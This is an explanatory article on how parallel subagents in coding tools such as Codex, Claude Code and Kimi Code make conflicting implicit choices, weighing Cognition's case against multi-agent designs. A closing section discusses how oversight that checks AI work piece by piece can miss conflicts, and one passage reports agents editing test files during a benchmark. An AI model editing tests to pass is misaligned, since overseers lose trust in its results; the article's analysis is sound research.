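# Conflicting implicit decisions among parallel subagents in multi-agent LLM systems

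## How a lead agent divides work among subagents

When the coding tool Kimi Code rebuilt python-fsutil, a Python library for handling files, it split the job among several instances of a language model working in parallel. One instance wrote a function that returns a file's permissions as an integer, and another wrote tests that expect a string such as "755".

Li, Li and colleagues describe the case in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of the coding tools Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Kimi Code (Moonshot AI). Each file looks correct on its own, and the problem appears only when the two are combined. In all three tools, a lead agent can split a task, start subagents that each do one part, and combine their results. Some writers call the lead agent an "orchestrator", "main agent" or "manager". According to *Subagents*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, this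 arrangement keeps test logs and other bulky output out of the main conversation and can save time when parts of the work are independent.

### An agent, its context and its trace

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on what it has seen so far. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post about Claude's Research feature, gives a similar definition. The model only turns text into more text, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the tools. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web search. The model writes a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model uses the updated text to write its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final message without a tool call.

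The context is the text a model reads when it chooses its next step: its instructions, the user's messages, and the calls and results so far. Only the context and what the model learned in training can affect that step. The context has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's research system truncated any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so its lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start. Codex and Claude Code compact a conversation that has grown too long, replacing the older part with a summary.

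The trace is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls, results and actions. It holds much the same material as the agent's context until compaction summarizes the context and drops details that the trace keeps. Kimi Code and Claude Code write each subagent's trace to a separate file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. People can read these files to debug a run, and a subagent can use its own history to resume work. The lead agent and the other subagents do not normally receive the files.

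### One parallel run, step by step

Li and colleagues examined one run of Kimi Code in detail. The tool had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for biological sequences, from the documentation and a copy it could run.

The lead agent first read the task and tried out the working copy. It then wrote the code that every command would need: a reader for sequence files, a dispatcher that sends each command to the right function, and a build script. It was the only agent at this stage, and its context contained the user's request, the whole conversation, every file it had opened and the result of every trial.

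How long this stage lasts depends on the tool. In the runs that used subagents, Codex started its first one after a median of 4.0% of the run, Claude Code after 22.1% and Kimi Code after 26.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tools delegate. Codex can launch a subagent from a single assignment and keep working before it has planned the rest. Claude Code writes a script that lays out many agent calls and their dependencies, and Kimi Code prepares a whole batch from a shared template. Codex starts subagents only when the user asks for them, whereas the lead agent in Claude Code or Kimi Code can decide to start them on its own.

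The lead agent then writes a brief, or set of instructions, for each subagent. In the seqtk run, the lead agent assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents 17.5 minutes after the start. Each subagent received particular source files, a description of the shared interface, and instructions to implement its commands and compare their output with that of the working copy. Anthropic recommends that a brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The lead agent had all 20 briefs in its context because it had written them, while each subagent had only its own.

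The lead agent starts subagents by calling a tool, much as it would to open a file. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists five subagent tools in the command-line version of Codex, for starting a subagent, sending it input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) documents an agent that launches subagents in parallel by making several start calls in one response. All 20 seqtk subagents began within 11 seconds of each other.

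A new subagent knows much less than the agent that started it. In Kimi Code, a subagent sees only the task description that the lead agent passed to it, not the main conversation, according to Moonshot AI's documentation page *Agents and subagents*. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent receives the task description, its own standing instructions, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. The subagent does not receive the earlier conversation or the files that the lead agent has already read.

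Claude Code also has an exception called a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation up to the moment it starts. Two forks that start together begin with the same conversation, but each then adds to its own copy and doesn't see the other's later steps.

While the subagents work, the files on disk may be all they share. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) report in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that a Codex subagent runs in the same container as the lead agent and edits the same workspace, but keeps its own conversation. It can open a file that another subagent has saved, but the file would contain the code without the reasoning behind it, and in the first minutes of a parallel batch there may be no saved files yet. Claude Code can instead give a subagent a separate working copy of the repository, so the others cannot see its unfinished files either.

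How much a lead agent can see while its subagents work depends on whether it waits for them. In Kimi Code's swarm mode, the lead agent stops until the whole batch has returned. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system also waited for each set of subagents to finish. Anthropic noted that it could not steer the subagents while it waited, and that they could not coordinate with each other. The lead agent in Codex keeps working and can exchange messages with its subagents. Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default and delivers each result to the lead agent in a later turn.

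Subagents send the lead agent reports that are short compared with the work behind them. In Kimi Code, only a subagent's final result enters the lead agent's context, without its intermediate thoughts and tool calls. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, likewise returns only the subagent's last piece of text, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven such systems. In coding work, the lead agent can also open the files that the subagent changed to see what it chose, but not what else it considered.

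The last step is to combine the parts. The lead agent checks that they connect, repairs what does not fit, and tests the whole. It is the first agent with access to all the results, but it may have little time left to use them. In the seqtk run, the lead agent never reached this step. It had assumed that a subagent could take up to two hours, and it was still waiting when the 40-minute run ended. Two subagents had reported by then, and the deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had already saved source files. The program built, but because of this timing error it lacked several commands and passed only 92 of 440 tests. In another Kimi Code run, eight subagents prepared the supporting files and checks for a text-extraction library while the lead agent wrote the core algorithm. The lead agent then merged all eight results before its final tests.

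In Claude Code, a subagent can repeat these steps as lead agent to subagents of its own, to a default depth of three layers. Kimi Code subagents cannot start their own subagents, according to its documentation.

### Implicit decisions and conflicts

An implicit decision is a choice built into an agent's output that the agent's brief did not settle and its report need not mention. The term comes from the principle that "actions carry implicit decisions" in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

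A subagent writing code has to make choices that its brief may not cover. It must choose a function's name, return type and argument order, the unit of a measurement, and what happens when a file is missing. It may mention a choice in its report, but it doesn't have to, and a report that listed every such choice would be nearly as long as the code.

Two implicit decisions conflict when each is acceptable alone but they are incompatible in the finished work. In the permissions case, the function returns integers and the tests expect strings. An integer never equals a string in Python, so the tests will fail whatever number the function returns. Changing either the function or the tests would fix this, so neither subagent made a mistake unless the original task specifies which type to use.

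A subagent's decision can be wrong without conflicting with another subagent's. In another Kimi Code run, the task required a Python package to export certain information about itself. The lead agent's brief omitted this requirement, and the subagent returned the relevant file unchanged. The error came from the gap between the brief and the task, since no other subagent had made a conflicting decision.

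Three other faults can be mistaken for conflicting decisions because they also make the combined result disappointing. One is a misread brief, as in Yan's example of a subagent that is asked to build the background for a Flappy Bird clone and produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros. A reader could find this error by comparing the background with its brief, without looking at any other part. When subagents' decisions conflict, that comparison reveals no error because each part satisfies its own brief.

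Two agents can also do the same work. When Anthropic's early lead agents gave briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", two subagents both investigated 2025 supply chains. Even if their findings agree completely, the system wastes effort and misses whatever the second subagent might have covered.

One agent can also overwrite another's file. In one Codex run, the lead agent wrote and built a file named test5.rs, and a subagent later replaced it with its own version. Separate working copies would have preserved the first version by keeping the two agents from writing to the same place. They would not have helped in the permissions case, where the function and the tests were in different files and neither was overwritten.

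One episode can involve more than one of these faults. The subagent that replaced test5.rs had also arranged the program's modules differently from the lead agent, so the lead agent had to reconcile the two layouts as well as deal with the lost file.

### From role-based frameworks to built-in subagents

Developers divided work among language models before coding tools did so on their own. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, gave agents the roles of a small software company and passed the work from one role to the next in a fixed order. AutoGen, which Microsoft released the same year, let developers set up conversations between agents. OpenAI released Swarm, a lightweight experimental framework, in 2024, and the Agents SDK, a version for production use, succeeded it in March 2025, according to a chronology by the software vendor OpenLink Software. In the role-based frameworks especially,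 a person decided beforehand which agents to use and what each would do.

By mid-2025 the model was making more of that decision. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system, which the company described that June, typically started three to five subagents at once to search for different aspects of a question. Coding tools used subagents in more limited ways. Yan observed the same month that Claude Code never worked in parallel with its subagents and usually had them answer a question rather than write code.

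That changed within a year. Moonshot AI introduced Agent Swarm with its Kimi K2.5 model on 27 January 2026. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says the system needs no predefined roles or hand-designed workflow. On 16 March, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that coding agents widely supported subagents. The next version of Agent Swarm, on 20 April, allowed up to 300 subagents at a time. OpenAI has since added a beta setting to its API that lets one root agent start a tree of subagents, as its *Multi-agent* explains.

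Li and colleagues tested July 2026 versions of the tools on LoopsBench, a benchmark of sustained software development. On the hard tasks, Claude Code created an average of 134 subagents per task, and the number open at once peaked at about 25 on average. Kimi Code created 67 per task, but its average peak was higher, at 37. Codex used far fewer, with an average peak of three or lower in every group of tasks.

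## Cognition's 2025 case against parallel subagents

Walden Yan, co-founder and chief product officer of Cognition, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" on 12 June 2025. He advised developers not to split a task among agents working in parallel, and criticised OpenAI's Swarm and Microsoft's AutoGen for encouraging this. Anthropic published its account of a multi-agent research system the next day.

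Yan is mainly concerned with agents that must run reliably for a long time. These agents take many steps, so an early error can spoil later ones. He thinks the best protection is "context engineering", which means building a system that automatically gives a model the information it needs at each step. Even a capable model can't do a job well if it doesn't know what the job involves.

His argument against parallel subagents runs roughly like this:

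1. Apart from what it learned in training, a model can act only on what its context contains.
2. A brief passes on only part of what the lead agent knows, so a subagent can misunderstand its job.
3. Giving each subagent the lead agent's full history would prevent many of these misunderstandings, but subagents that run at the same time still can't see each other's work.
4. Every action settles some details that nobody specified.
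5. Two parallel subagents can therefore settle related details in incompatible ways, and the lead agent has to deal with the mismatch afterwards.
6. These problems are serious enough that developers should, by default, rule out any design that allows them.

Points 1 to 5 show that conflicts can happen. Point 6 also depends on how often they happen and how much damage they do.

### The two versions of the Flappy Bird example

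Flappy Bird is a mobile game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between green pipes. Yan imagines a lead agent that has to build a clone of it. One subagent has to build a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes (the areas the game uses to detect collisions), and another has to build a bird that the player can move up and down.

In Yan's first version of the example, both subagents do their subtasks wrong. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine the two into a game.

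Yan doesn't think it is enough to copy the user's original request into each brief, though this would tell both subagents which game they are cloning. In a real product, the user has usually exchanged several messages with the lead agent, which has often used tools to work out how to divide the task. Any detail from that history could change what a brief means. For example, the user might have mentioned that the game must run on an old phone, or the lead agent might have found existing code for the bird's movement. Yan therefore recommends that agents share their full traces as well as individual messages.

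He then retells the example with that change, giving each agent the context of the agents before it. The bird and the background may still come out in completely different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing and they make different assumptions about something nobody settled in advance. From this he draws his other principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and "conflicting decisions carry bad results".

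The shared traces can't prevent the mismatch because, when two subagents start together, the history they receive ends when the lead agent divides the work. One might then draw its pipes as coarse pixel art while the other gives its bird smooth outlines and shading. Neither choice was in the lead agent's history, so a more complete copy wouldn't have helped. Two Claude Code forks that start together could clash in the same way.

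Yan thinks every action should ideally be informed by everything else in the system. He accepts that limited context windows sometimes make this impossible, and that developers have to decide how much complexity to accept for more reliability. In his view, the simplest design that follows both principles is a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history on very long tasks.

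### What the September talk added

Yan returned to the example in a September 2025 talk. According to the host's write-up, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, splitting a task among agents is like a game of telephone, in which details disappear as one player passes the message to the next. To limit the loss, a subagent should see everything the lead agent saw and did, and the agent that produces the final result should see everything from all the agents before it.

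Even then, parallel subagents can clash in style, duplicate code or use different APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of functions through which one piece of software uses another). For example, one subagent might store data through a library the project already uses while another brings in a different library for the same purpose. Either choice would work alone, but the finished program might need both libraries or a rewrite of one part.

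Duplicated code is a less clear case. If two subagents each write a function that parses dates, the program can run with both copies, so the immediate harm is wasted work and extra code to maintain. The copies conflict only if they behave differently, for instance if one reads 03/04 as 3 April and the other as 4 March.

The write-up also describes this problem in subagents that only read. They can return contradictory information, and the lead agent then has to choose between their reports without having seen everything they saw. Contradictory reports are still easier to catch than conflicting code, because both reports arrive in the lead agent's context, while a function and its tests can disagree without either subagent mentioning it.

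### Edit-apply models

Yan supports his argument with two examples from real coding tools. One is the edit-apply model, which he says was common in 2024 and which Cognition used in Devin. Many large models were then bad at producing a diff, a precisely formatted list of the lines to change in a file. So developers had the large model describe the change in ordinary text and gave that description to a small model, which rewrote the whole file.

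In May 2024, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced a model of this kind. A powerful general model planned a difficult edit in a chat, and the specialised model then applied it, a step Cursor thought should be straightforward and instant. Cursor reported that the specialised model had 70 billion parameters, produced about 1,000 tokens per second and outperformed GPT-4 and GPT-4o at applying edits.

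In Yan's experience, the small model often misread its instructions and made a wrong edit because of a very slight ambiguity. He said in the September talk that when people complained online about bad edits in AI code editors, the cause was often that the large model had left out a detail or hadn't been specific enough. He wrote that by June 2025, a single model more often decided on an edit and made it in one action.

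This example shows that information can be lost between a model that plans and a model that acts, even when the only task is editing one file. The small model started only after the large one had finished, so the example doesn't show parallel agents making conflicting choices. It is much more direct evidence for Yan's advice to share context than for his warning about implicit decisions.

Dividing the work could also be better than the alternatives. Yan says that rewriting the file with a small model was more reliable than asking a large model for a diff. Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) reported state-of-the-art benchmark results from a similar division, with an "Architect" model describing the solution and an "Editor" model turning it into file edits. Developers in 2024 had reason to accept some misread instructions because large models' own edits failed so often.

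### Claude Code in June 2025

Yan's other example is Claude Code, which at the time used subagents cautiously, mostly to answer questions. He said this was because a subagent lacked the context to do more, and because several subagents running in parallel might give conflicting answers. He also saw a benefit in keeping the details of a subagent's search out of the main agent's context.

Messages between Claude Code and its model, logged on 2 June by Willison (2025) in *claude-trace*, support part of this description. Subagents could search and read files but not edit them or run shell commands. The main agent could send a subagent only one message and receive only one back, so it was instructed to write a highly detailed task description.

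The same instructions told the main agent to start several subagents at once "whenever possible", so parallel subagents were part of the design, at least for searching. *Claude Code: Subagent Deep Dive* (2025) describes a user's test from that month, in which four subagents explored different parts of a codebase at the same time and each finished in 76 to 137 seconds. Claude Code would run up to ten subagents at once and queue further tasks.

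The claim that subagents couldn't write is less certain. Anthropic announced in its changelog for 18 April 2025 that the tool for starting subagents could now write files and run shell commands. The user's test fits this, since the subagents ran a shell command that waits for a set time. Willison's log includes a tool called View, which Anthropic had renamed Read on 25 April, so he may have been running an older version. Yan was probably right about how people usually used subagents, but by June only habit and instructions, not a technical barrier, seem to have kept subagents from writing.

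Anthropic's *Claude Code: Best practices for agentic coding* also gave a different reason for the habit. It recommended subagents for checking details and investigating questions early in a task, because this saved space in the main context with little loss of efficiency. It didn't warn that parallel writers would clash, and it described Anthropic engineers who kept three or four copies of a repository and ran a separate Claude on a different task in each. People chose those tasks and checked on progress, which avoided much of the difficulty Yan had in mind, but several agents were still writing code at once.

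Claude Code's design is compatible with Yan's theory, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had tried parallel writing and found it failed. Yan's description of Claude Code also soon went out of date. Users could create their own specialised subagents from 24 July 2025, and Anthropic's later guide, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, describes subagents that can change files and run in parallel.

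### Is the example too contrived?

Yan supports his argument with engineering experience and an invented example. He doesn't report how many tasks Cognition tried with parallel subagents, how many failed because of conflicting choices, or how a single agent performed on the same tasks. Cognition also had a commercial interest in the argument because it sold an agent built on these principles. Yan says that the theories are "likely not perfect" and that he expects them to change.

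He anticipates the complaint that Flappy Bird is a contrived example, and answers that most real tasks have many layers of detail and that agents can miscommunicate about any of them. Five days later, the rival vendor Cosine published *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, which called the example a toy and a straw man. Cosine argued that in practice an orchestrator keeps the overall context and makes sure the subagents stay aligned. It pointed to its own product, AutoPM, which it said had scored 72% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs.

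If the score is accurate, a system with several agents can do well on realistic work. But Cosine didn't compare AutoPM with a single agent using the same model, and it didn't say how often the subagents wrote code in parallel or how the orchestrator noticed a clash. The lead agent in Yan's retold example has the overall context, but this doesn't help because the two art styles aren't in anyone's context until the subagents choose them.

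The Flappy Bird example has another weakness. The task is to clone a game with a particular look, so if the bird and the background differ in style, at least one of them probably differs from the original too, and a reviewer could call that a plain mistake. The python-fsutil case is a clearer example, and it came from a real run of a coding tool, so the basic problem doesn't depend on Yan's example.

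It is less clear whether the problem is common enough to justify a general rule. One commenter in a Hacker News thread about Yan's essay accused him of designing a bad system and then condemning every system of the same class. Another said he had successfully run parallel edits on different components of one codebase since June, although he reviewed the changes as they came in because an agent sometimes went off course. These comments are anecdotal, as is most of the evidence for Yan's position.

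Yan's advice to rule out parallel designs by default makes sense if subagents face many choices that have to match and mismatches take a lot of work to fix, but he gives no figures for either. Suppose two subagents both face 20 such choices and agree on each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they agree 99% of the time, it rises to about 82%. Two copies of the same model may well tend to make the same choices, which would help, and some mismatches take only a minute to fix.

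### Would a better brief prevent the clash?

A lead agent could avoid the mismatch in the Flappy Bird example by putting the art style in both briefs. This is consistent with Yan's explanation, since he blames assumptions that were "not prescribed upfront". He also advocated planning in the September talk, and said that Devin spends considerable time reading code and writing a plan before it starts.

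His remarks about long conversations and earlier tool calls answer only part of this objection. They explain why a subagent might not know something the lead agent knows. But the lead agent may not have considered the art style at all, in which case it has nothing to pass on.

Yan leaves one step of the argument unstated. To write a brief that prevents every conflict, the lead agent would have to predict which details two subagents will both depend on before either has started. That is easy for the art style of a small game but harder for the return type of one function in a library with hundreds of them. A brief that settled every such detail would contain a good part of the code. A better brief will prevent the conflicts that the lead agent can foresee, and their number will vary from task to task.

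Sharing more context can also cause problems. In the Hacker News thread, a developer described an agent that searched the web for recipes and sent them by text message. The pages it retrieved took up so much of its context that it stopped following its formatting instructions, and moving the search to a subagent fixed this. Another commenter wanted subagents that criticise a solution to start without the main agent's history, so that its earlier choices wouldn't influence them. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) later reported much the same about code review at Cognition. Yan's advice to share full traces therefore applies best to agents whose outputs have to fit together, and less well to a search or an independent review.

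### Why the agents couldn't talk it out

Yan's essay makes one claim about the structure of parallel work and another about the models of 2025. The structural claim is that two agents working at the same time can make incompatible choices if neither sees what the other has chosen. This can happen however capable the models are, since two skilled illustrators in separate rooms could also produce a bird and a background that don't match. Better models might still make conflicts rarer by following conventions more consistently or mentioning more of their choices in their reports.

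Yan argued that agents couldn't resolve such differences by talking. He compared them to two engineers who cause a merge conflict by editing the same lines of a file, then discuss the problem and agree on a solution. He thought that agents in June 2025 couldn't hold this kind of long, proactive discussion with much more reliability than a single agent would provide. In the September talk, he explained that collaboration takes a lot of intelligence because an engineer has to keep track of what a colleague knows, doesn't understand and needs to hear.

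The comparison leaves out the difficulty of noticing a conflict. Version-control software flags edits to the same lines, but not clashes between separate files, as in the python-fsutil case. Even agents that were excellent at negotiating would first have to notice the disagreement, or tell each other about their choices before they knew which ones mattered.

Yan expected the ability to communicate to "come for free" as single agents got better at working with people. In April 2026 he wrote that models had become better at summarising their context for collaborators, but that agents still didn't communicate with each other by default, because training hadn't required it. Cognition had to work specifically on getting its agents to pass messages through a manager. By then he was recommending some multi-agent designs, provided only one agent did the writing, and he still saw little adoption of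 systems with many parallel writers. In August 2026 Anthropic added a way for separate Claude Code sessions on macOS and Linux to send each other findings and decisions.

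## What kinds of choices conflict, and how often

Parallel subagents can make conflicting choices about style (how the work looks or reads), interfaces (how two parts connect) or assumptions (what one part takes for granted about the rest). These three kinds of conflict surface at different times, and tests catch some much more reliably than others.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), a study of code changes that agents propose to shared repositories, sorts conflicts into three types. In a textual conflict, the merge fails because the software can't reconcile the two changes. In a build conflict, the merge succeeds, but the program doesn't compile or fails an automatic check of its source code. In a semantic conflict, the program merges and builds, but its parts rely on contradictory logic.

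### Style

Style covers names, code layout, visual design and the choice between equivalent ways of writing something. The mismatched bird and background in Yan's Flappy Bird example are a style conflict.

One model's style can vary a lot between identical runs. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same settings each produced between 10 and 17 source files and between 41 and 626 lines of hand-written CSS, the code that controls a web page's colours, fonts and layout. Each run built the whole program, so its choices didn't have to match those of other runs. But if two subagents varied this much while building different pages of one website, the pages could easily look unrelated.

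People usually notice style conflicts when they look at the finished product or edit the code later. Functional tests miss these conflicts because they check what a program does, and a button works equally well in either of two colours. A linter, which checks code against style rules, can catch inconsistent names, and a screenshot comparison can catch a wrong colour. But someone must first write the rule or choose the reference picture, and including it in the subagents' briefs would have settled the choice.

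Formatting differences can surface earlier, when the code is merged. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents add different features to the same repository and then merged their work. Some merges failed only because the agents had indented their code or placed their braces differently. The researchers trained a small model to resolve these cases, which left the overall scores largely unchanged. A mismatch in visual design can take more work to fix, because someone may have to redo one of the parts.

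A naming choice can also become an interface choice. If one subagent writes user_id and another writes userId for variables inside their own functions, the mismatch affects only readability. But if they use those names for the same field in data that one part sends to the other, the receiving part won't find the field.

### Interfaces

In the python-fsutil run, the subagents that wrote the implementation and the tests had no complete description of the functions they shared. According to Li and colleagues, the clash over file permissions was one of several, since other tests assumed function signatures (the names and arguments used to call a function) that differed from the implementation's. When the lead agent first ran the tests on the combined library, it got nine failures and had to reconcile the tests with the implementation.

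This conflict surfaced early because it was between the implementation and its tests. A failing test doesn't show which of the two to change, so the lead agent had to work that out from the original task. If the implementation subagent had written its own tests, they would presumably have checked for an integer and passed. The conflict would then have surfaced only when other code tried to use the permissions as text.

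How soon an interface conflict surfaces also depends on the programming language. In a language that checks types before a program runs, such as Rust, a wrong type or missing argument usually stops the build. Python generally raises an error only when it reaches the faulty line. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of one class, and one stored students in a list while the other used a dictionary. The class would load normally in Python but fail when one agent's code tried to append a student to the other's dictionary.

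Ordinary tests catch most interface conflicts if they make one part call the other. In NL2Repo, a benchmark used by Lyu and colleagues, the hidden tests check each module of a library on its own, so a module can pass while another part still calls it incorrectly. The hidden tests in ProgramBench, which they also used, run the whole program, so they can pass only once the modules are connected.

### Assumptions

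Two subagents can use the same data type but interpret its values differently. File permissions such as 755 are written in octal (base eight), and octal 755 is 493 in decimal. If one subagent's code returned the integer 755 for these permissions and another's expected 493, a type checker would not catch the mismatch because both values are integers.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a more elaborate example. Two agents start from a service that reads and writes prices in a database. The first adds a cache that keeps a copy of each price after someone looks it up, and makes the existing update function clear that copy. The second adds a bulk update function that writes straight to the database. Both changes work alone, and they merge without a textual conflict. But if a user looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns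 the cached 100.

A test can catch this by looking up a price, running a bulk update and looking up the price again. But neither agent has much reason to write that test, because the first doesn't know about the bulk update and the second doesn't know about the cache. Conflicts over assumptions often appear only after a particular sequence of events or with an unusual input, so they can go undetected in a test run that would catch most interface conflicts.

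Subagents can also make different assumptions about who will supply a shared component. In a run that Lyu and colleagues describe, the lead agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are running. The subagents wrote them as if the core would provide this access, but no agent had built it. An interpreter written by a single agent passed 76 tests that this one failed, and 69 of those tests needed the call stack.

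Agents can miss a conflict of this kind even when they coordinate. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that avoided a textual conflict by agreeing on which lines each would edit. The agents never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and they failed the task.

### How likely two subagents are to agree

Suppose an agent chooses option i with probability pᵢ. Two agents that choose independently will both pick option i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they agree is

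P(agree) = p₁² + p₂² + … = Σ pᵢ²

Suppose a choice has two options and the model picks one of them 90% of the time. Two agents choosing independently agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is lower than 90% because either agent can depart from the default. If a task has ten independent choices like this, the chance that the agents match on all of them is 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.14. Adding agents also makes a full match less likely. On a single choice, 20 subagents would all pick a 90% default about 12% of the time.

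The 90% figure is invented, and real choices aren't fully independent. An agent that picks one convention from a familiar library will probably pick others from it too. The calculation also counts every mismatch equally, although many do no harm. It mainly shows that agents with strong shared preferences can still have a good chance of a mismatch somewhere when they make many choices.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, estimate the same quantity from data. Their Coordination Index is the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. They gave models and people questions with several equally valid answers, under three instructions. One instruction was simply to pick an answer, which is the closest of the three to the situation of a subagent that doesn't know its choice has to match another's. Under that instruction,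 the models agreed with each other more often than people did. Models from the same family agreed more than a mixed group.

### Why copies of a model share defaults

Copies of one model have the same weights, so given exactly the same context, they assign essentially the same probabilities to the options and tend to favour the same ones.

Even different models can share coding defaults. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents from two providers on web services written with Flask, a Python framework. When the existing code contained no relevant example, all four favoured the same option in each of six pairs. For instance, they preferred integer IDs and field names in the style of user_id. In 59 of 60 runs, they chose a dictionary rather than a chain of if-statements to select which function to call. By the formula above, two such runs would make the same choice about 97% of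 the time.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) offers broader evidence from ordinary text. It compared answers to open-ended prompts by turning each answer into a vector and measuring how closely the vectors align, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Mean similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model, 0.750 for different models and 0.657 for different people. But answers can score as similar without reflecting the same choices, just as two functions can look almost identical and return different types. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that the similarity thresholds in an earlier study of this kind can't separate shared ideas from the effects of a common prompt and writing style.

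### Why copies still diverge

Two copies of a model with the same context can diverge because the software that runs the model usually samples each token, so it sometimes picks a less likely one. Each token becomes part of the context for the next step, so one early difference can lead an agent to open a different file, see different code and settle on a different design. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on this variation, notes that a coding agent given the same issue twice might inspect different files and write different tests.

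Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, doesn't remove all the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 agent runs. Even at temperature zero, scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points between runs.

Parallel subagents also start with different briefs and soon open different files, so their contexts differ. If one agent picks option i with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ, they agree with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ, which can be very low even when each has a strong preference. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs when all the existing endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) used the opposite of the agents' usual option. In the 60 runs that tested how agents select a function,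 none used a dictionary, which had been their usual option.

At the rates in that experiment, a subagent that has read those endpoints and one that has read nothing relevant would match less than 2% of the time, although both behave predictably. If both had read the same endpoints, they would nearly always match. At least for choices like these, the files each subagent happens to open could therefore matter more than sampling randomness.

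### When the agents need to choose differently

Shared defaults are a disadvantage when two subagents need to make different choices. In a Claude Code run that Li and colleagues describe, two subagents each created a temporary folder for test files and named it /tmp/t1. After one had filled the folder, the other deleted and recreated it, and the first unknowingly continued with the wrong files. Either subagent could have used that name safely alone.

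*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested both kinds of coordination by having copies of 13 models play single-round games without communicating. The researchers told each copy that the other player was running the same model. The scoring scale runs from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 as a standard game-theoretic baseline. In games that reward matching, copies tended to settle on the same action. In games that reward different actions, several of the smaller open models scored below −0.5 because both copies often made the same choice. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly every type of game.

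The commercial models' results suggest that capable copies can sometimes work out how to make different choices. But the players in these games knew that another copy was choosing at the same time, and they could see how the payoffs depended on both choices. A subagent writing a date parser usually has no warning that another subagent may be writing one too.

Thinking for longer may not help agents coordinate either. Aharon and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of two open models and found no clear improvement. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two copies that both chose the first one could see different orders and pick different answers.

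### Why checking each part can't find a conflict

If the briefs in the permissions case left the type open, a reviewer who checked the function and the tests each against its own brief would have approved both, because the conflict is between the two parts. Checking each part more thoroughly doesn't reveal such a conflict unless the reviewer adds information about the other part, such as a rule that permissions are always strings. The reviewer would then be checking against a shared contract that neither brief contained.

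Xia and colleagues built this idea into their measure of interference. They run the same set of tests on change A alone, on change B alone and on the two combined. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in each case, the count of interference failures is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

This is the number of tests that fail with both changes combined but pass with either change alone. It depends on how the tests are written. In the price example, a test that looks up a price before and after a bulk update would count only if it could also run sensibly on each change alone.

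Such a count can easily go wrong, as the researchers' first attempt at grading did. They tested each separate change only on its own task's tests, but tested the combination on both sets. If change B alone broke one of task A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran all the tests in every condition, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

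Checking every pair of parts would be more work than checking each part, since twenty subagents form 190 pairs. Xia and colleagues also point out that a failure might require a combination of three or more changes, even when every pair works. Testing the finished program avoids checking each combination separately, but it catches only the conflicts that its tests trigger.

#### Oversight that checks work in pieces

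This matters for schemes that oversee a large piece of AI work by checking many small pieces of it. Factored cognition, for example, breaks a hard question into subquestions that people or models can answer without seeing the whole problem. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested a version in which a model writes the subquestions, answers each in a separate context, and uses the answers to respond to the original question. The separation should keep a misleading hint in the original question from influencing every step.

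An overseer who checks each answer separately could approve answers that don't fit together. Suppose the question is whether a company's revenue per employee rose last year. One answer gives revenue for a financial year that ended in March, and another gives the number of employees in December. Both figures are correct, but dividing one by the other mixes two dates.

In the same experiments, a subquestion can refer to an earlier answer, and the model waits for that answer before continuing. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) likewise has the model list each subproblem's dependencies and solve them first. Both approaches handle the dependencies that the model notices when it divides the problem, but the model in the revenue example might not notice that both subquestions depend on the choice of year.

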